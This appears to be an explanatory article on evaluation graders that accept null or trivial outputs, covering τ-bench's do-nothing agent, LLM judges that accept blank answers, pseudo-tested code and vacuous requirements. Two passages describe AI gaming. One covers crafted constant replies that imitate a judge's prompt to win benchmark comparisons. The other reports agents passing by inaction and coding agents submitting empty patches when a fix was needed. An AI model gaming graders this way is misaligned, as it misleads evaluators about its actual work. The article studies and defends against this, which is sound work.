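τ-bench's design is defensible. If a ticket is non-refundable, the database should show no refund, and a grader that required some change would fail an agent that acted correctly. Sierra says that comparing database states lets it "objectively measure" an agent's decision-making. Impossible requests are also worth testing, because a customer-service agent that refunds every ticket would cost the company a lot of money.

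*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) claims that the database check captures both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions. That can't be true of impossible tasks, because an agent that never read the request passes them. In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the audit, Kang calls a refusal based on looking up the ticket "a true success" and objects that doing nothing gets the same grade.

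The scores of do-nothing agents matter for real agents too, because a real agent can leave the database unchanged for bad reasons. It may misunderstand the customer, fail to find the booking, or promise a refund and never issue it. On an impossible task, all of these count as passes. A pass on such a task shows that the agent avoided a harmful change, which is useful to know, but not why it did so.

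The auditors classify the fault in two ways. In their main text, they use τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, since an agent can pass without knowing the airline's rules. On their score sheet, they give it full marks for task validity and deduct points for outcome validity instead. UIUC Kang Lab, which publishes the checklist's scores online, likewise gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. The score sheet's classification is better because the tasks are sensible and the grader needs to examine more than the final database.

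### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to require a reason for refusing. The designer could add "non-refundable" to the required text, or have an LLM judge check that the reply gives the correct reason. An empty reply would then fail. A substring check would still accept an agent that recites the database if the phrase appears there, and either check would accept an agent that tells every customer their ticket is non-refundable, on tickets where that is true.

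Reporting scores on impossible tasks separately exposes agents that always refuse. A do-nothing agent would score 100% on the impossible tasks and 0% on the others, while an agent that grants every request would do badly on the impossible ones. An experiment by ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, shows why both scores are needed. The group gave coding agents a bug that an earlier agent had tried and failed to fix, and told them to fix it or abstain if it was already resolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted an empty patch 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 94% of the time, although the bug still needed fixing. If the group had tested only bugs that were already fixed, this much abstaining would have looked like good judgement.

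The easiest remedy is to publish a trivial agent's score. The grader stays the same, but readers can see that 35% on the airline tasks is no evidence of skill. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes an item for reporting a trivial agent's results. Of the ten benchmarks assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, got credit for this, because it included a search engine's results.

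Developers who keep impossible tasks in a benchmark should ideally do all three. They can add separate reporting to old results immediately if they kept a verdict for each task.

### Why subtracting the floor is wrong

Subtracting the do-nothing agent's score of 38% from another agent's score on the airline tasks doesn't show which tasks that agent can handle. Suppose two agents both score 62%, or 31 of the 50 tasks, which becomes 24% after the subtraction. One grants every request and does so correctly whenever the request is allowed. The other refuses every impossible request but handles few of the rest.

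| Agent | Possible tasks passed (of 31) | Impossible tasks passed (of 19) | Score | Score minus floor | Score on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | 31 | 0 | 62% | 24% | 100% |
| Refuses well, acts poorly | 12 | 19 | 62% | 24% | 39% |
| Does nothing | 0 | 19 | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Subtraction gives the first two agents the same result, although one did all the possible tasks and the other did 12. The agent that grants everything got no passes from the impossible tasks, so there was nothing to subtract.

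Let f be the floor (the do-nothing agent's score), a the share of all tasks that the agent passes and the do-nothing agent fails, and b the share that both pass. The agent's score is a + b, so subtracting the floor gives a + b − f. This equals a only if b = f, meaning that the agent passed every task the do-nothing agent passed. DeepSeek R1 failed some of those tasks, and subtracting the floor would give it a score of −28%.

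On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, and solving for k removes the effect of luck. In τ-bench, the do-nothing agent always passes the same 19 tasks, so the correction has to be made task by task. The evaluator sets those 19 tasks aside, calculates the score on the others, and reports the two results side by side. Deleting the 19 tasks would hide that an agent that grants everything would also make 19 improper refunds or changes.

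### Repairs since the audit

The auditors keep a public code repository for the checklist, and a post by ddkang invites developers to contribute patches for existing benchmarks. A patch affects published results only if the people running the benchmark install it.

Princeton has removed faulty airline tasks from its evaluations. *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the remaining 26 and lists the reasons for dropping the others, such as wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's rules, vague instructions and dates in the past. The top accuracy is 83.1% on the cleaned set and 58.8% on the original.

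The reasons for removing tasks do not include that an agent could pass them by doing nothing, so the removals may not have lowered a do-nothing agent's score. Such an agent would now score 0% if all 19 impossible tasks were among the 24 removed, and 73% (19 out of 26) if none were. Both extremes are unlikely, but without a published score for a do-nothing agent, the true figure could be anywhere between them.

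Reviewing only failed runs, a common way to look for faulty tasks, would also miss this problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used two language models to judge from the records of failed airline runs whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. This method can find false rejections, but it can't find tasks that a do-nothing agent wrongly passes, because those runs aren't recorded as failures.

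Sierra has since replaced the original benchmark. Barres, one of its developers, says τ²-bench was released in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. According to *Tau-Bench*, τ²-bench can check more than the database, including what the agent told the customer and which actions it took. These checks could distinguish a reasoned refusal from inaction, but only on tasks that use them, for example by requiring the agent to look up the booking and explain the rule.

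For τ³-bench, Sierra corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks, drawing on an audit by Amazon and changes proposed by Anthropic and others. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement says the fixes tighten the grading criteria, but not how the benchmark now grades impossible requests. In the new banking tasks, success still depends on whether the agent made the correct database updates. A do-nothing agent would still pass any task that expects no updates and has no other check. Running such an agent on the current version would show how many of these tasks remain.

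## Do language models used as judges accept empty or constant answers?

Many LLM judges accept answers with no content. In published tests, they did so at rates from 0% to over 90%, depending on the judge, the questions and the exact characters in the answer. A developer can usually trace this failure to a faulty line of code in a programmed grader but not in an LLM judge, so developers have to give the judge empty answers and count how many it accepts.

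Researchers have tested judges with two kinds of answer. A naive trivial answer, such as a blank space or the word "Solution", is one a failing model might produce by accident. A crafted constant answer is a fixed text designed to get a high score from a judge. A judge that accepts naive answers is unreliable in everyday use, while crafted answers matter mostly where someone has a reason to cheat.

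The judge's task also varies. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), distinguishes judges that assess one output from judges that compare two. A judge that assesses one output often also gets a reference answer, which ought to make a blank answer easy to reject.

### Ten answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a large test of naive answers on judges that had the reference answer. They used ten responses:

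- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
- the openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution"
- the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

The blank space is the closest of the ten responses to an empty answer. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and one of the responses, and had to output YES if the response's final answer matched the reference and NO if it didn't. The standard prompt also told judges to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

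The questions came from five datasets. Three are mathematical: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school problems) and AIME (an American competition for strong students). The other two cover many subjects. The five datasets have 18,252 questions in total, and each judge graded ten responses to every question, giving about 180,000 verdicts. None of the ten responses answers anything, so every YES was a false acceptance.

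The table gives the percentage of these responses that each judge accepted. "Highest" is the judge's highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one dataset. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models trained for grading, and the rest are general-purpose.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Blank space, GSM8K | Blank space, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 92.4 |
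| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 89.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 35.9 | 29.0 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 14.8 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 53.4 | 66.8 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 8.5 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Zhao and colleagues write that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. But in their detailed results, the 35% rate was for a blank space on GSM8K, and the highest rate for a colon was 24.4%. GPT-4o's highest acceptance rate overall, 53.6%, was for a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step.

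Acceptance rates depended heavily on both the trivial answer and the questions. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 35.9% of the time but a comma only 0.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always rejected blank spaces on one of the general datasets but accepted most of them on MATH. Testing GPT-4o only with commas, or Claude only on that general dataset, would have revealed almost no errors.

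A judge can have this fault and still score well on ordinary accuracy tests. Qwen2.5 72B accepted two-thirds of the responses with no content, although it scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer. It also agreed closely with human graders on 500 other answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Those answers were genuine attempts by another model, so they would reveal little about how a judge treats a blank.

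A smaller test found the same fault, but at very different rates. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, gave 16 judges 13 kinds of bad answer to 471 maths problems. One kind, "empty symbols", includes answers such as a single opening brace. Depending on the judge, between 0.2% and 44.4% of these were accepted. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 0.4%, but it accepted 91% of colons on GSM8K in Zhao and colleagues' test. A judge's false-acceptance rate therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt and the questions, so a developer can't look it up by the model's name.

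### Empty answers and a newer judge

The judges in those two tests all date from 2025 or earlier, and published checks of newer ones are small. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) report one such check in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* They studied a system that splits a model's solution into steps, has LLM judges check each step, and either certifies the answer or declines to. To count how many certified answers were right, they had another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compare them with the answer key. They first tested this grader on 473 cases whose correct verdict they knew.

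| Question set | Cases | Empty answers rejected | Errors on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 200 | 40 of 40 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 159 | 28 of 30 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 114 | 29 of 30 | 0 |

The grader got all 373 other cases right, including whole numbers that were wrong by one and correct answers in unusual notation. Its only mistakes were on the three cases with nothing to compare. Its instructions were to reject placeholders, refusals and incomplete answers.

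This grader did much better than most of the judges from 2025, as did the judging model in *Back to Basics*, which rejected every empty run. But the sample is small. The grader accepted 2 of 30 on AIME, so the 95% interval for its true acceptance rate there is about 2% to 21%. Gupta and colleagues didn't need the grader to catch empty answers, because the program that loads the answers automatically marks empty ones wrong, and none of the certified answers was empty.

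Empty answers occur in practice. When the same researchers sampled 3,000 answers to the GPQA questions from Qwen3 14B, 358 (about 12%) were empty. A rule in code detects empty answers more reliably than a judge does, but it won't catch an answer that consists of the word "Solution".

A judge can also reject an answer once and accept the same answer later. Gupta and colleagues ran one version of their certifying system four times on the same 100 questions with the same random seed, and the share of certified answers that were correct ranged from 68% to 83%. They attribute the differences to the servers running the models, which don't process every request identically. Each run involved many model calls at a setting that allows some randomness, so a single judge with randomness turned down should vary less. But if a judge accepts a particular blank answer one time in ten, a single trial has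 a 90% chance of missing the fault.

### Training a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues found the fault when a model they were training began to answer nearly every question with a short opener, and they went on to train judges that would resist such answers. They started from the data behind Multi-sub RM, which has 160,000 examples. Each consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. To these they added 20,000 examples, made as follows:

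1. They picked questions at random from the existing data.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence, which typically restates the task, for instance by announcing that the solution requires the mode, the median and the average.
4. They labelled every one of these sentences NO.

They made sure none of the ten test responses was in the new data, then trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples. The smaller judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the test responses on average and 2.9% at worst. The larger one, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst.

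The added examples explain only part of the improvement. Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM are both trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, which accepted 12.6% before this training. Multi-sub RM, trained on only the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1%, though it also used a different prompt. The extra 20,000 examples mainly fixed a weakness on one of the general datasets, where Multi-sub RM accepted blank spaces, colons and "Thought process:" about 11% of the time.

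Training a judge on so many examples of rejection could make it reject correct answers too. The results on ordinary answers show little sign of that:

| Test | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| Agreement with human graders (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.90 |

So the price was about half a percentage point on the easier benchmark, against a gain of nearly two points on the harder one.

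It's less clear how far the trained judges' resistance extends. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their openers and easily found new ones that worked on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50% of the time on GSM8K, and even accepted "mental process" 16% of the time. A list of banned phrases would therefore always be incomplete. They report these results only for GPT-4o, not for the judges they trained. They also leave open whether phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, would work too.

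Training can also make a judge more likely to accept empty answers. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge on labelled examples of grading. On real answers, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. But it also accepted 29.5% of "empty symbols", up from 23.6%. The difference from Zhao and colleagues' result may come from the training data, since their 20,000 extra examples taught the judge specifically about answers with no content. The two judges also differ in size and in how they reach a verdict, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

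### Constant replies crafted to win

Many chat benchmarks have no reference answers, so the judge either scores a model's reply or compares it with another model's reply to the same question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three such benchmarks with null models, which are programs that ignore the question and always return the same text. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions and Arena-Hard-Auto has 500, and both report how often the judge prefers the model's reply to one from a version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores replies from 1 to 10. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 was the judge for all three.

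On AlpacaEval 2.0, simple constant answers won less than 1% of comparisons, whether the program always replied "Pick me!" or always gave a longer text praising the answer as accurate and relevant.

Constant answers crafted to score well did very well. The crafted answer imitates the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge treats part of the answer as the material it is supposed to grade. An automated search then adds text that raises the score further.

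| Reply | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted by hand | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Crafted, then improved by search | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified real model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The search used questions from a public dataset, not from the benchmarks, so keeping a benchmark's questions secret would not have prevented the cheating. AlpacaEval corrects its scores for judges' preference for long replies, which raised the score of the short constant reply. Without the correction, the reply would have scored 76.9%.

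These scores are dated, since they come from one judge that is almost three years old. The variation between judges is more informative. When Zheng and colleagues used Llama 3 models as judges, the handmade reply won under 3% of comparisons. After they ran a new search aimed at each judge, the resulting reply won 95%. A judge may therefore resist a crafted reply only because the reply was designed for a different judge.

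Two simple defences didn't work. The first was to publish only reworded versions of the judge's prompt and keep the real one private. In a test with the smaller Llama 3 judge, a reply built on the reworded versions still won 92% of comparisons under the real prompt. The second was to filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the filter didn't flag the handmade reply.

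A person reading a null model's replies would notice the problem at once, but the same text also works when appended to real answers. When Zheng and colleagues added it to replies from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, that model's win rate rose above 90%. The appended text is harder to spot, and a test with trivial outputs alone would not find it.

"Pick me!" hardly ever won on AlpacaEval, while a blank space often passed in Zhao and colleagues' test, but the two tasks differ. On AlpacaEval, the judge always compares the output with a competent reply to the same question, and it needs little skill to prefer that reply. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the only competent text in the prompt was the reference answer.

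### Why judges accept answers with no content

Nobody has established the cause. The best clue is an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, average acceptance of the ten responses changed as follows:

| Dataset | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
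| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| General reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conjecture that large models, when given the question, tend to solve it themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference instead of the candidate's. If the two match, the judge outputs YES, whatever the candidate wrote. They had noticed Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally doing this.

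The conjecture fits only some of the results. It predicts that a judge will accept fewer blank answers to questions it can't solve, and GPT-4o's average fell from 21.5% on GSM8K to 3.6% on AIME, which is far harder. But Llama 3 70B's average rose slightly, from 83.4% to 89.1%, even though that model was much weaker at competition maths than at school arithmetic. The conjecture also doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 72B still accepted half of the responses on the general-reasoning questions when it had no question to solve. Some judges may tend to output YES whenever the prompt contains a plausible answer.

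The missing question might also explain why Qwen2.5 72B did so much better in Huang and colleagues' test. They describe adding the question to the prompt as an improvement for the judges trained to grade, which suggests that the general-purpose judges may have graded answers without it. But they also write that they paired every bad answer with its problem, so this explanation is uncertain.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar effect on a different task, in which judges look for false or unsupported statements without access to the source text. Removing the question raised the judges' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and on bad outputs, from 0.645 to 0.790. The researchers had predicted a drop of at least 0.10. The study didn't use trivial answers, but it shows that seeing the question can make a judge less accurate.

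Removing the question doesn't work in every case, because a judge may need it to recognise equivalent answers. Huang and colleagues give the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are equal if the problem is about angles. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for maths and being careful about doing so elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues have a different explanation. They suggest that a misleading answer can steer a judge's reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a judge to ignore superficial features. In their test, most judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and nearly all of these were easy to fool with at least one kind of bad answer. The two xVerify judges, which their developers trained to output a verdict directly, accepted only 0.2% of "empty symbols".

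The part about reasoning can't be a full explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges also had to output YES or NO with no explanation, and several accepted most of the blank answers. The part about training has more support, because Multi-sub RM and the Master-RM judges were also trained to give verdicts without explanations, and they had the lowest acceptance rates in that test.

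Asking judges for reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step and used the majority of five verdicts on each answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, acceptance fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on the multi-subject questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K. These results show that majority voting doesn't help when a judge makes the same mistake nearly every time. Since reasoning and voting changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

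The evidence is mixed on whether larger judges accept fewer trivial answers. Among Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted few trivial answers and had good accuracy, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more. The smallest, with half a billion, accepted the fewest, but its agreement with human graders was close to chance. Huang and colleagues found that larger judges were usually harder to fool, although versions specialised in maths remained weak at every size.

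### Essay scoring before language models

Automated essay scoring had this problem long before LLM judges. ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, developed e-rater, a program that scores essays. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts how the program worked and invited them to write essays that it would score wrongly. Two trained readers scored the same essays for comparison. The experts were more successful at getting scores that were too high than too low. According to a later summary of the study (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), ETS added flags to e-rater that identify problem essays of this sort.

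The cause is better understood for these programs. Perelman explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they measure numerical features that tend to accompany good writing. His BABEL Generator produces incoherent essays full of such features, and several scoring programs gave them high scores. In 2018 ETS researchers described an addition to e-rater that can recognise BABEL essays, but like a list of banned openers, it doesn't fix the scoring itself.

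## What do software engineers find when they delete code and rerun the tests?

They find that some deletions cause no test to fail. When researchers emptied 28,808 functions in 21 Java projects, one at a time, no test failed for 2,540 of them, or about 9%. A test suite is a grader, and a program with an emptied function is close to a null candidate, so software engineers were measuring this problem years before anyone ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench.

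### Mutation testing

A common measure of a test suite is coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. But a test can run a piece of code without checking what it did. Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, measures the checking. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small fault, for instance a minus sign in place of a plus, and reruns the tests. Researchers call the faulty copy a mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant, and otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed:

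mutation score = mutants killed / mutants made

The method is slow because a large program has many places to insert a small fault, and each mutant needs its own test run. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them, and no general procedure can identify all of these mutants.

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) describes a tool that removes all the code inside a function and reruns the tests. The altered function is called an extreme mutant. If the original function returns a value, the tool makes two mutants that each return a fixed value, such as 0 and 1 for a whole number, or an empty string and "A" for text. A function is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass with every one of its extreme mutants.

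Extreme mutation takes far fewer test runs than ordinary mutation. In an example from *Descartes* (2018), which describes a tool for extreme mutation, two mutants were enough to show that a function was pseudo-tested. An ordinary mutation tool made 45 mutants of the same function.

### A function that does nothing

Niedermayr and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small class, given here in Python instead of Java:

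```python
class Calculation:
    def __init__(self):
        self.value = 0
    def add(self, x):
        self.value += x
    def is_even(self):
        return self.value % 2 == 0

calc = Calculation()
calc.add(6)
assert calc.is_even()
```

The test at the bottom runs every line of the class, so coverage is 100%. But with an empty body, `add` leaves the value at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes and `add` is pseudo-tested.

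A second test that adds 3 and expects an odd result would fix this. The table shows how several faulty versions do on the two tests:

| Version | Add 6, expect even | Add 3, expect odd |
|---|---|---|
| Original | pass | pass |
| `add` does nothing | pass | fail |
| `is_even` always returns true | pass | fail |
| `is_even` always returns false | fail | pass |
| `add` subtracts x | pass | pass |
| `add` replaces the value with x | pass | pass |

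With only the first test, `is_even` counts as tested, because the version that always returns false fails it. But the version that always returns true passes, just as a constant answer can pass a weak grader. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls such functions partially tested.

The last two rows are ordinary mutants, and both survive. The mutant that subtracts is harmless because a number and its negative are either both even or both odd, so no test that uses only these two functions could tell it from the original. The mutant that replaces the value has a real bug, since adding 3 and then 2 leaves the value at 2 instead of 5. The two tests miss this bug even though they reject every extreme mutant.

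### How many functions are pseudo-tested

Niedermayr and colleagues studied 14 open-source Java projects. In six of them, they ran unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. In the other eight, they ran system tests, which run the whole application and compare the result with the expected one. On average, 11% of the functions that the unit tests ran were pseudo-tested, compared with 35% for the system tests.

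In individual projects, the share of functions that the tests ran but did not effectively test ranged from 1.9% to 71.4%. LittleProxy had the highest share. Its system tests ran 45% of the functions but effectively tested only about 13%. Niedermayr and colleagues concluded that coverage is a usable guide to the quality of unit tests but not of system tests.

Graders for AI agents have more in common with system tests, because they usually check the end result of many steps. The 35% figure is therefore the more worrying one, but it is also less certain, because it averages eight projects with very different rates, and some had few system tests (Struts 2 had six).

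The figures for 21 projects come from *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018), which repeated the experiment with a different tool and mostly different projects. The study left out functions that few developers would test, such as one-line functions that only return a stored value. Every project still had some pseudo-tested functions, from 1% to 46% of those analysed. SCIFIO, a library for scientific images, had the highest share. Most of its pseudo-tested functions insert metadata into medical images, and the tests never check whether the metadata is there.

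Vera-Pérez and colleagues also ran ordinary mutation testing on the same projects. In every project, the tests killed a smaller share of the mutants in pseudo-tested functions than in other functions. In SCIFIO, the shares were 1% and 84%.

The two methods sometimes give different results. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, an ordinary tool made 69 mutants of one function, and the tests killed them all. Yet the tests still passed with the whole function emptied. They had caught the mutants because each one crashed the program, which an empty function doesn't do. *Descartes* describes the opposite case, a function whose extreme mutants all died while some ordinary ones survived. So a grader that rejects slightly wrong candidates can still accept an empty one, and a tester needs to try both.

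### What developers thought of the cases

Vera-Pérez and colleagues picked out eight faulty tests in seven of the projects. For four of them they wrote a repair and sent it to the developers:

| Project | What the test did | Why it passed with the function emptied |
|---|---|---|
| Commons IO | Sent data to two outputs and checked that they were equal | Both outputs were empty |
| Commons Codec | Compared pairs of names | It never looked at the results |
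| Commons Collections | Tried a forbidden operation and caught the error | It never checked that an error had occurred |
| AWS SDK | Placed its check inside a function that the tested code should call | The check never ran |

The first of these is the same fault as in a grader that compares an empty query result with an empty reference. The developers accepted all four repairs. In Commons Codec, adding the missing check also revealed that one of the test's pairs of names was wrong.

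The other three teams got only a description of the problem. One developer wrote new tests, one team opened a general issue, and the team behind Apache Flink took no further action. Flink's test checked that loading a configuration didn't overwrite a certain value. The test still passed with the loading code deleted, because a function that loads nothing overwrites nothing. The developers replied that checking for overwriting was exactly what the test was designed to do. An agent can also pass τ-bench's impossible tasks by doing nothing.

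Vera-Pérez and colleagues then reviewed 101 pseudo-tested functions with the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more testing. The developers cared about functions that were central to the project, widely used, or responsible for checking inputs. They didn't want to spend time on generated code, debugging messages, or functions that only pass a call on to another.

Most of these excuses don't apply to a benchmark. A grader exists only to check the code its task asks for, so if it passes a submission without that code, the benchmark's designer should fix the grader.

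### Repairing programs by deletion

Automatic repair tools made the problem worse, because they search for any version of the program that passes the tests. GenProg, the best known, starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It changes the program at random, keeps the versions that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. Its developers reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in real programs.

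Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the 414 patches behind that result in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Only 110 produced the right outputs on the test inputs, and only 5 of those were correct repairs, covering 2 of the 105 defects.

The other 304 patches passed because of faults in the graders. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code zero. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter. A bad patch could therefore crash the test script, and GenProg would count the crash as a pass.

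Of the 110 patches that passed the tests properly, 104 had the same effect as deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so deleting the feature made the failure go away. One such patch for libtiff deleted a faulty safety check and reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. They compared it with GenProg and two similar tools, using corrected graders:

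| Tool | Defects attempted | Defects with a patch that passes | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as tools with a far larger range of possible repairs. Its result is a baseline, like the do-nothing agent's score on τ-bench, and GenProg's results looked impressive only until someone measured that baseline. Deletion is occasionally the correct repair. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the human developers had also just deleted an `if` statement.

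Better tests kept GenProg from producing incorrect patches but didn't help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the graders, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches.

The clearest example of a null candidate passing also comes from GenProg. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts how MIT Lincoln Labs ran it on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so they passed when GenProg's "repair" made the program always return an empty list. The toy sorting grader described earlier had the same flaw.

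### Requirements that hold because nothing happens

Engineers who design computer chips often use model checking, in which a program examines every possible behaviour of a design to see whether it meets a requirement. A typical requirement is that every request eventually gets a grant:

AG(request → AF grant)

AG means "at every moment of every possible run", and AF means "at some later moment, whatever happens". If a design mistake prevents requests from ever occurring, the requirement holds regardless of how the design handles grants. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. The term also applies to a sorting test that uses an empty list.

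In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of requirements passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the description of the environment. These figures come from one laboratory and from designs that had not yet been debugged, so later runs should have fewer vacuous passes. "Always" also seems too strong as a general rule, since Ben-David and Kupferman write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity results meaningless.

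Beer and colleagues' method for detecting vacuous passes works like this:

1. The model checker confirms that the requirement holds.
2. The engineer, or a program, replaces "grant" with something that can never happen. The new requirement is that every request is eventually followed by an impossible event, which is true only if there are no requests.
3. The model checker tests the new requirement. If it holds as well, the original passed vacuously.
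4. If it fails, the model checker shows a run that contains a request. Since the original requirement holds, the request in that run does get its grant.

*Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, which extended the method to a much wider class of requirements, calls the run in step 4 an "interesting witness". Under the general definition in *LASA* (2025), a paper on using language models to write requirements for chips, a design satisfies a requirement vacuously if the requirement holds and some part of the requirement makes no difference to the result.

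Mutation testing changes the program and keeps the tests. Vacuity detection changes the requirement and keeps the design. The second approach works on ordinary graders too. The citation grader described earlier accepts a summary if `all(exists(c) for c in citations)` is true. To find out whether it examined anything, a developer can replace the check with one that always fails:

```python
all(False for c in citations)
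```

If this is still true, there were no citations and the original pass was vacuous.

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested graders that decide whether an AI agent has finished a step of its work. They found 47 vacuous graders in their own catalogue of 69 tasks, all in code that had passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but its search pattern was built from a list of known citations, so it didn't check an invented case cited to a series of law reports missing from that list. A summary containing such a citation could pass, so a grader can pass vacuously even when the output isn't empty.

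They repaired the graders and tested them on 209 deliberately ruined outputs. The graders accepted none, but the same outputs had guided the repairs. When they damaged outputs in new ways, the graders accepted 23.3% of them. Both rates, and the count of 47, apply only to their own code.

### Proofs against a specification that says nothing

Formal verification can prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, but the proof is only as useful as the specification. For example, every program meets the specification "the result can be anything", including a program that returns nothing.

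Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using language models for most of the work. One task concerns a plotting library that sometimes cut off part of a histogram. The repaired function has to return the smallest box that contains a list of points. The specification has two parts:

- If the function returns no box, the list of points must be empty.
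- If it returns a box, every point must lie inside, and each side of the box must touch a point.

Without the first part, a function that never returned a box would meet the specification. If the second part didn't require the box's sides to touch points, a function could meet the specification by returning a box far too big for the plot.

Ma and colleagues accept a specification only if a reference solution verifies and the original buggy code does not. The second condition rules out specifications that any code would satisfy. They also require that most small mutants of the reference solution fail to verify. Finally, language models act as auditors by trying to write incorrect code that still verifies. The auditors can miss flaws, so their approval is weaker evidence than the mechanical checks.

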